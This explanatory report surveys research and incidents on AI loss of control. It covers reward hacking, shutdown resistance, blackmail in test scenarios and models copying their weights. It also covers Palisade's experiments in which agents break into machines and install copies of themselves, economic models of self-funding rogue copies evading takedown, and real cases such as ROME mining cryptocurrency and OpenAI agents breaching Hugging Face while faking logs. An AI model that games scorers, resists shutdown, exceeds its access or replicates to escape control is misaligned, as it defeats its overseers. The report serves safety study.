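The effect varies considerably between models and tasks. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase during o3's training was smaller and the evidence for it was mixed. The researchers also compared ordinary models with versions that had learned to reward-hack. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3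 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. This course project studied a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume all such training has the same effect.

### Why varied training might favour strategies that work everywhere

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

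Training in many environments can favor habits that help in all of them over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the system can practice a trick that works only there up to 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, it can practice each such trick at most 100 times, but it can still practice a habit that helps everywhere, such as working out what the grader checks, up to 10,000 times.

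*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, builds a toy model of this process. Each attempt either includes reasoning about reward or does not, and each approach has its own success rate, which improves with use. In a single environment, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it starts out more successful and the other approach does not catch up, or if it improves much faster. Training in more environments favors reasoning about reward, as long as the skill carries over between them. If the training is varied enough, a model that seldom reasons about reward at the start may do so habitually by the end.

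The essay warns against taking the details of its model seriously. For example, the model assumes, probably falsely, that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help a system that does think about reward. A commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between environments just as well and is not a cause for concern. Training in varied environments favours general strategies, but a further argument is needed to show that the winning strategy will be harmful.

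The same mathematics would apply to power-seeking if gaining power were rewarded in enough training environments. Ordinary coding exercises seldom offer chances to gain power, but long tasks with budgets, servers and competitors might. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that motives centred on scoring well will arise, partly because developers can change what training encourages. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to disobey.

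### Models that kept working after a shutdown order

The best-known experiment on shutdown comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, and was first reported in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that its machine was about to shut down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

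Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In their 2025 re-analysis of an early version of the experiment, they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. When Palisade also tried clearer wording, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after one clarification, but only 2% under the strongest wording. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance, and adds that nothing in the task could have caused significant harm.

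Ambiguity probably explains most of the original result. A model that treats "finish the problems" as the more important instruction has misjudged what its user wants, which is different from trying to survive. But operators in an emergency will not always choose the best wording, and a small failure rate matters more when a system runs in many copies. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 2% chance of resisting, about 20 would keep running after an order to stop.

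A single puzzle is also a narrow basis for conclusions about shutdown in general. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's steps through a task (a trajectory) into a shutdown test. Researchers could then test shutdown in many kinds of work, including tasks where stopping has a real downside.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025) tested more serious misconduct by placing 16 models from several developers in fictional companies as email agents. In one scenario, the agent learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in up to 96% of runs. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 engaged in such misconduct even after acknowledging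 that it was unethical. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave few other options, and knew of no such case in real use.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research in a 2025 paper, "Lessons from a Chimp". They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for clearer hypotheses, proper control conditions and fewer descriptions that attribute human motives to models.

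The criticism applies well to the blackmail scenario. An affair, a threat and an email account make an obvious plot, and language models are trained on many stories like it. The high rate of blackmail shows that safety training did not prevent it in that situation, but gives little idea of how often a model would get into such a situation or what it would do with better options. The criticism applies much less to the o3 experiment, which compared copies that differed only in the documents they had seen, used choices with no moral content as well as dishonest ones, and included models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. The documents were false, though, so this experiment was also partly artificial.

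Models often recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that this had become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test might behave worse because it is playing along with a story about a rogue AI, or better because it expects someone to be checking. Anthropic's blackmail experiment gives some evidence of better behaviour. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where its reasoning treated the scenario as real, and in 6.5% of those where it treated it as a test. However, the runs were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the difference.

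Højmark and colleagues found the same problem when they tested for reward-seeking by stating the grader's preferences openly. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that reasons this way passes the test because it is seeking reward. OpenAI likewise considers it unclear how good behaviour will carry over to real use if that behaviour depends on what a model believes its environment rewards.

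One response is to measure what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. Anthropic used a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is fairly direct evidence that the representation affects what the model does, and it does not depend on a contrived scenario.

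### Predicting loss of control from smaller tests

Most of these experiments examine one kind of misconduct at a time. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues tried to combine them into a single measure. They divided the risk into three factors: misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to continue despite monitoring. They measured these with 29 tasks and multiplied the three scores, which reflects the idea that a system is dangerous only if it has all three at once. A model that scored 0.8 on motive and capability but only 0.1 on the third factor would get 0.064, the same as a model that scored 0.4 on all three.

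To test the measure, they ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a separate AI monitor missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only 13 models, this figure is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation.

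GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar capabilities, so capability alone did not explain the differences in failure rates. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models showed stronger misaligned motives when they reasoned at length before acting than when they answered directly. Fine-tuning and monitoring aimed at a model's particular weaknesses lowered its failure rate without much loss of general performance.

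These results are useful for comparing models, but they do not yet predict loss of control. The same team designed both the tests and the simulated cases, using the same list of 13 aspects of behaviour, so that overlap may explain some of the correlation. Each scenario also starts from a particular motive, so the failure rates do not show how often such motives arise in ordinary use.

### A drive for power or a drive to finish the task?

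Much of the disagreement about these experiments arises because different tendencies can produce the same behaviour. The table compares an agent that pursues only its task with one that seeks power or survival for its own sake.

| Situation | Drive to finish the task | Drive for power or survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown order before the task is done | May resist | Resists |
| Shutdown order after the task is done | Complies | Resists |
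| Access to extra servers that the task does not need | Ignores them | Takes them |
| A dishonest shortcut that brings a higher score but no lasting advantage | Takes it | Has little reason to take it |

Palisade's experiment belongs in the first row, where either drive can lead to resistance, so its result doesn't show which one was responsible. The broken promises and much of the reward hacking belong in the last row. The agents that stopped checking before they acted also fit a drive to finish, although they may only have been following a habit learned in training. The blackmail scenario comes closest to showing a drive for survival, but there too the agent had an assigned goal that its replacement might have threatened.

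The evidence suggests that at least some models are driven to finish tasks and score well, but it gives little support for a general drive for power. Even the drive to finish tasks and score well is inconsistent. Redwood Research describes the misalignment of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent", and the null result on Olmo 3 suggests that the training method alone does not guarantee reward-seeking.

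A drive to finish tasks is still relevant to loss of control, because the argument from instrumental convergence does not depend on a system wanting power for its own sake. The o3 snapshots gave too little weight to a promise when breaking it would let them finish a task. However, the task was a short coding exercise, and the only thing they took was an editing tool they had promised not to use.

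## How could an uncontrolled system obtain money, computers and copies of itself?

In 2024 METR described one way AI systems could obtain money, computers and copies of themselves, a threat model it called rogue replication. In this scenario, AI agents obtain a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), earn or steal money, obtain computing power, run copies of the model, and survive people's attempts to shut them down. The central ability is autonomous replication, or setting up working copies on other machines without human help. It matters for loss of control because people would have to find and disable every copy, and any copy they missed could start again.

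Sourbut (2026) points out in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents have already broken into outside systems and out of their own containment, but full escape is still hypothetical. Most of what researchers know about the separate steps of an escape comes from laboratory tests.

### The baseline from 2025

RepliBench, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, breaks replication into 20 families of small tasks. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require, buying compute from a cloud provider, copying out a model's weights and setting up a copy that keeps running. On 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

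AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and compute, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If a single failure ended the attempt, a system with a 60% chance of success at each of five steps would complete all five about 8% of the time.

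### Getting hold of a model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the first step is already complete for these models. In 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, abilities that appear in closed models will usually reach downloadable ones within a year.

An agent built on a closed model would have to copy the weights out of its developer's systems. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether Claude 3 Opus would try to do this (recounted in Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). After training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The test gave the model an easy opportunity,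 so the results are evidence about how willing it was to copy its weights, not about whether a model could get past a developer's security.

An agent might not need to move its weights, because developers already run many copies of their best models for internal work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report examined whether agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without anyone's authorisation or knowledge, and whether they might try. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust, and METR expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. This conclusion is more likely to be too mild than too harsh, because the companies could withdraw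 without anyone outside knowing and METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

### Earning or stealing money

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence from human sponsors. At the first level, a person supplies the agent's accounts and compute and can stop it by taking them away. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a single host. At the third, it can move or copy itself between hosts, and at the fourth, it also rewrites its own strategies and code as conditions change. To reach the second level, an agent's expected revenue must cover the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

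The evidence that agents can earn money is thin. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, but Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

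Such an improvement would make each acceptable result much cheaper. If each attempt cost $20 in compute, an agent that succeeded 2.5% of the time would spend $800 on average for every acceptable result, and one that succeeded 41.3% of the time would spend about $48. However, the index does not measure profit. A self-funding agent would also have to find clients, persuade them to pay and deal with complaints, and Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that counts both revenue and costs.

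An agent also needs somewhere to keep its money. Banks check who their customers are, but anyone with the cryptographic key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that being able to acquire cryptocurrency is almost the same as being able to acquire resources, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools of their own. The evidence does not fully support that term, because a wallet that nobody can freeze does not keep an agent running if its server shuts down.

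An agent that stole money would not need customers. It could steal funds directly, or steal computing time and use it to make money, as an experimental agent called ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency on its developers' hardware.

### Obtaining computers

Renting is the simplest way to get compute. Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, for a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that can run a fairly capable open model. A larger model needs two newer H100s, which they price at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair.

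The main obstacle to renting computers is the identity check, which models still could not reliably pass in February 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists passing these checks among the main remaining gaps in models' abilities, along with lasting deployment and overcoming realistic security. But some services sell servers or access to AI models for cryptocurrency, so the checks cover only part of the market. Earlier models also got past a simpler check, a website's test that they were human, by claiming to have impaired vision and persuading a person to solve the puzzle.

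An agent that breaks into machines doesn't need an account, but most servers on the internet have no GPU large enough to run a capable model. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

Smaller models could make an uncontrolled system less dependent on data centers. In October 2026 Anthropic said its experiments suggested that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and ordinary malware has spread through such devices for years. A model small enough to run on an oven will be much weaker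 than one that needs a rack of GPUs, so Anthropic's warning is more about large numbers of weak agents than the escape of a very capable one.

### Palisade's replication experiment

In May 2026, Palisade Research published the first demonstration of a model breaking into a machine and installing a complete working copy of itself there. Earlier studies had given the model access to the target from the start, and in one of them the open model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts.

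Air and colleagues put an agent and a target machine on an isolated network. The target ran a web application with a known type of security flaw. The agent received one prompt to break in, obtain login details and install a full copy of the model on the target, and it had no human help after that. The copy had to include the weights, the software that runs them and the agent program that lets the model use tools. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

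The researchers told every model to replicate, so the study measured the models' ability to do so, not their tendency to. The commercial models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba that the researchers had placed on the starting machine.

| Model | Released | What it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals |
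| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

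These samples are small, but the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of roughly 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%. Excluding refusals affects GPT-5.4's result more, because it refused 46 of its 82 runs. Counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Refusals are not a dependable barrier, though, because they varied with the wording of the request, and anyone with an open model's weights can train them away.

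Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in only 2. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of 36. These steps require moving large files and installing software, ordinary system administration that customers want agents to do well. Developers are therefore likely to keep improving these skills, even if none intends to make replication easier.

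Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third machine. The copy on the third then did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different type of flaw. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

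This run shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The researchers measured each hop separately for Qwen3.5-122B and found success rates of 19%, 9% and 6%. If the hops were independent and the agent had one try at each, it would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts.

The targets were also deliberately weak. Each had a single, easily exploited flaw, and none had the firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection that a company would normally use. The web applications exposed login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. The researchers gave the agent its target's address and made sure the machine had suitable GPUs, so the experiment didn't test the search for such a machine, which they consider the hardest part. In later tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.2, an open model, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish,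 but only after Anthropic had removed some security steps, as Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports.

### Copying to avoid termination

The researchers at Palisade ordered their agents to replicate. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a reason to replicate without using that word. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, they ran each agent as a service on a cluster (a group of machines under common management) while an automated process kept removing instances of it. They warned the agent that its instances might be removed and told it to keep its service continuously available. The agent could succeed only by setting up a separate deployment that the process did not touch.

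Eighteen of the 21 model variants started extra instances in at least some runs, but only seven completed the escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest escape rate, at 70% of its runs. Many of the others kept adding instances to the deployment that the process was shrinking, which achieved nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash went beyond three instances in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%, so a system can waste a lot of resources without becoming any harder to shut down.

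The agents had been assigned the task of staying available, so these results are not evidence of a wish to survive. They also copied a ready-made package within a cluster they had permission to use, which is much easier than moving to a stranger's machine. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes other experiments, by Xudong Pan of Fudan University, in which 11 of 32 models replicated after only a hint about survival, such as the prompt "prevent yourself from being killed". AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests up to 2025.

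The survival of copies depends on how fast people find them. Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, whereas the security company Mandiant put the median time for organisations to detect an intrusion at 10 days in 2024. Large file transfers and busy GPUs can reveal replication, but both are also everyday activity at companies that work with AI. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than a billion in 30 hours, but a shortage of usable machines would stop the growth long before then.

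### When would copies multiply?

Qu and colleagues give a simple condition for a population of agents to persist, which is that new copies have to appear faster than people take old ones down. For agents that rent their computers, the rate of new copies depends on profit. Suppose each copy earns R dollars a day and costs C to run, setting up a new copy costs K, and people take down a fraction d of the copies each day. If the agents spend all their profit on new copies, the population grows each day by

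(R − C)/K − d

The system breaks even when each copy earns enough to cover its running cost and its share of the cost of replacing copies that people take down. This can be written as R = C + dK, where R is a copy's revenue over a given period, C is its running cost over that period, d is the fraction of copies that people take down in that period, and K is the cost of replacing one copy.

These numbers are illustrative. Renting an A100 at $1.50 an hour costs $36 a day, and tools and fees add $4, so the daily cost per copy, C, is $40. Setting up a new copy costs $200, including deposits and failed attempts. If each copy earns $50 a day, it makes a profit of $10, enough to pay for one new copy every 20 days. Before accounting for takedowns, the number of copies grows by 5% a day.

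| Taken down each day | Net change each day | 1,000 copies after 100 days | Income each copy needs to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | +3% | about 19,200 | $44 |
| 4% | +1% | about 2,700 | $48 |
| 5% | 0 | 1,000 | $50 |
| 6% | −1% | about 370 | $52 |
| 8% | −3% | about 50 | $56 |

Raising the takedown rate from 4% to 6% turns growth into decline. At the higher rate, defenders remove the average copy after about 17 days instead of 25. They could shrink the population without catching every copy quickly, but they would have to keep going, because 370 copies would start to multiply again if the takedown rate fell back to 4%.

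A small change in income has a similar effect. With 4% taken down each day, growth stops if income falls from $50 to $48. This could easily happen as the copies multiply, since they would compete for the same jobs and push up the price of GPUs. Many such populations would therefore level off. The formula also assumes that takedowns are spread evenly. Copies that all rented from one cloud provider, or shared one wallet, could disappear in a day even if the takedown rate had been low until then.

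A system that runs copies of itself on hacked machines doesn't pay for computing, so it depends less on money and more on finding machines. If people clean up 5% of the machines each day, each copy must, on average, find and take over another suitable machine at least once every 20 days to keep the number of copies from falling. Palisade's experiment gives no estimate of how often an agent could do that.

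*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates a fleet of servers that has to pay for itself. The servers share freely licensed videos and follow fixed rules, with no language model involved. Every twelve hours, these rules determine whether each server renews its lease, rents and sets up a new server, or passes its remaining Bitcoin to a healthier one before shutting down. The simulation ran the program intended for real use, but with replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server marketplace.

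In the first run, the fleet received €10,000 and no income. It grew to 33 servers and died out on day 153. The same money would have kept a single server running for about eight and a half years at €98 a month, so copying without income only used up the money faster. In the second run, the servers received payments set at ten times their rent, though about half of these were lost in the simulated network. The fleet then stayed between roughly 40 and 80 servers for 510 days, under a ceiling the researchers set because of their own computer's limits. Nobody in the simulation was trying to shut the fleet down, and the income was far higher than such a service could realistically earn. The experiment shows that software can manage the renting and copying, but not that it could find enough paying customers.

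### What a superintelligent system could do differently

The same equation would apply to a superintelligent system, with different numbers. If each copy earned $500 a day at the costs above, each copy's profit would pay for 2.3 new copies a day, and people would have to remove the average copy within about ten hours to stop the population growing. An income of $500 a day is a reasonable assumption because such a system would, by definition, outperform people at virtually all kinds of work. At that income, the supply of computers would limit the population's growth, rather than money.

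An uncontrolled system could also earn money legally. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scenario in which an escaped agent pays for part of its compute with bug bounties, the rewards companies offer to people who report security flaws. A superintelligent system could also sell software, research or investment advice. This would bring in more money than crime for as long as there were customers. It would also lower the takedown rate, because satisfied customers, unlike victims of theft, have no reason to call the police, and agents that did good work and paid their bills might attract no attention at all.

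Bank accounts, contracts and companies generally require a legally responsible person, but this barrier is weaker if the system can recruit people. It could hire someone to open an account or act as a director, and that person might think they were working for an ordinary online business. If the system messaged 100,000 people and one in a thousand agreed, it would have 100 helpers.

There is some evidence that more capable models are more persuasive. AISI found that larger models shifted people's political attitudes more in conversation, and that training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. Changing someone's opinion in an experiment is very different from getting them to take a legal risk for a stranger. But a system with money could often pay people it couldn't persuade, and if it needed only a few dozen helpers, it could succeed even if almost everyone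 it asked refused.

Some people would knowingly help an uncontrolled system. Qu and colleagues expect that early self-funding agents will probably send part of their earnings to the developers who launched them, because this gives someone a reason to build them. In one arrangement, each copy has its own wallet and transfers some of its surplus to one shared with the developer. The developer then profits from every copy and loses money when one shuts down. The developer could stop copies that rely only on the shared wallet by withdrawing its funds, but copies with their own wallets would keep running.

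Hardware is a stronger constraint than identity checks, and it might limit a superintelligent system more than a weaker one. Palisade's smaller models ran on a single GPU, but the most capable systems may need specialised data centres. There are few of these, and their owners know where they are. A system that escaped onto rented or stolen machines might lose most of its ability. It could try to train a smaller model to imitate it, or find a way to run the full model on less hardware, but nobody knows how much ability it would keep. If it would keep very little, spreading copies across the internet would be a poor strategy for a superintelligent system, and shutting down a few large sites might be enough to stop it.

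An uncontrolled system might do better to stay with its developer than to copy itself elsewhere. In the *Signals in the Noise* scenario, the agent first asks its developer for more compute through requests that look legitimate, and only later copies itself to other computers. A system that earned its developer a lot of money would have little need to disguise these requests. The developer would buy the chips, pass the identity checks, pay for the electricity and protect the weights from theft. People could still switch the system off, at least in principle, but nobody would be trying to, so the growth equation would no longer describe its situation.

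## What happened when real AI systems slipped out of their operators' control?

AI agents have already taken computing power without permission, outside any experiment designed to test whether they would. An early case was ROME, an experimental agent that researchers at Alibaba described in a technical report at the end of 2025. They were training it to write code and use a command line when the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning, and their times matched particular episodes of the agent's training. ROME had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency, which its instructions had never mentioned.

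The researchers called these events "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL [reinforcement learning] optimization". This explanation fits instrumental convergence, but they published too little to test it. They do not report how many coins were mined or how much processor time was lost, identify the wallet's owner, or include any record of the agent's reasoning. Mining may have served some goal, or the agent may have reproduced a routine common in online code. The harms they mention are higher costs and legal exposure.

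### Early signs at OpenAI

In the best-documented case, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to training runs in the spring.

On 8 May an agent was unintentionally given an impossible task. It had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. To get around the restriction, it tried to misuse one of the few services it could access, an internal store of software packages. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file realised that other agents might read what it wrote there, and left a note asking for help. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents were using the store to share information and reach the internet.

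OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this well before the attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
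| 5 July | After agents overloaded the store, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They rebuilt the store and blocked the known flaw, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |

Rebuilding the store erased the agents' messages, but the research model behind most of the later activity had trained while the message board and internet access were available. Within a day of the restart, agents had found new ways to reach both.

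### Three days inside Hugging Face

The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and had never intended to release. The rest ran on a version of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

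The agents had no direct internet connection, but containment failed because they could reach an internal service that had one, and flaws in that service let them send requests through it.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and posted them to the message board. The next day, agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal credentials and then to run commands. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They obtained four private code repositories, some private data, and credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

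Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model was behind it, Scientific American reported. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

By then, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own research systems. A security tool raised an alert shortly after noon (UTC) on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

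Stopping the models completely took longer. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but it found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. The models were on the company's own computers, and its staff were searching for them at the time.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". They had worked out the correct flags within hours, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, which OpenAI's version did not do.

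### Why hundreds of agents joined in

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

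The board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting. A second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first one's notes and started assigning work. Some agents tried to replace the target program with an easier one, and others tried to falsify their logs or learn how the scorer worked.

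The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. OpenAI emphasises that agents were looking for answers online, whereas METR concludes that most wanted information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer as a reason, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 expressed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. An AI model assigned these labels and METR had little time to check them, so the counts are approximate. The figure of 66 matters most for the argument about resources, because it suggests that many agents wanted access without knowing exactly what they would use it for.

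Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One that still had a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It expected the scorer to disqualify it anyway, so it thought it had little to lose. Even so, such behaviour fits better with agents that wanted the group to succeed, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate. It is hard to explain by a drive for survival.

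Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

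The agents also engaged in a good deal of deception, mostly aimed at the scorer. At least 20% of them showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and 96 transcripts contained faked command results. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, although some agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions when submitting them to Hugging Face.

The evidence that agents rarely tried to deceive people has limits. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model gave a misleading account. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, before agents gained their greatest access to the company's internal systems.

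### How training and impossible tasks contributed

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find the board and join in. Persistence is useful when a task has a solution, but on these tasks it gave agents more time to look for forbidden ways to succeed.

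Training had rewarded some of those methods. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs. This is reward hacking, but the methods are more serious than writing expected answers into a program.

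When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the same models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Both results are reassuring about products on sale, but less so about a new model's first months, when developers may run it with safeguards off to find out what it can do.

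### Claude and the supposed simulation

Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases on 30 July, and the company found a fourth in August. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside testing partner had left the connection open by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) distinguishes these cases from OpenAI's because the Claude models did not have to escape.

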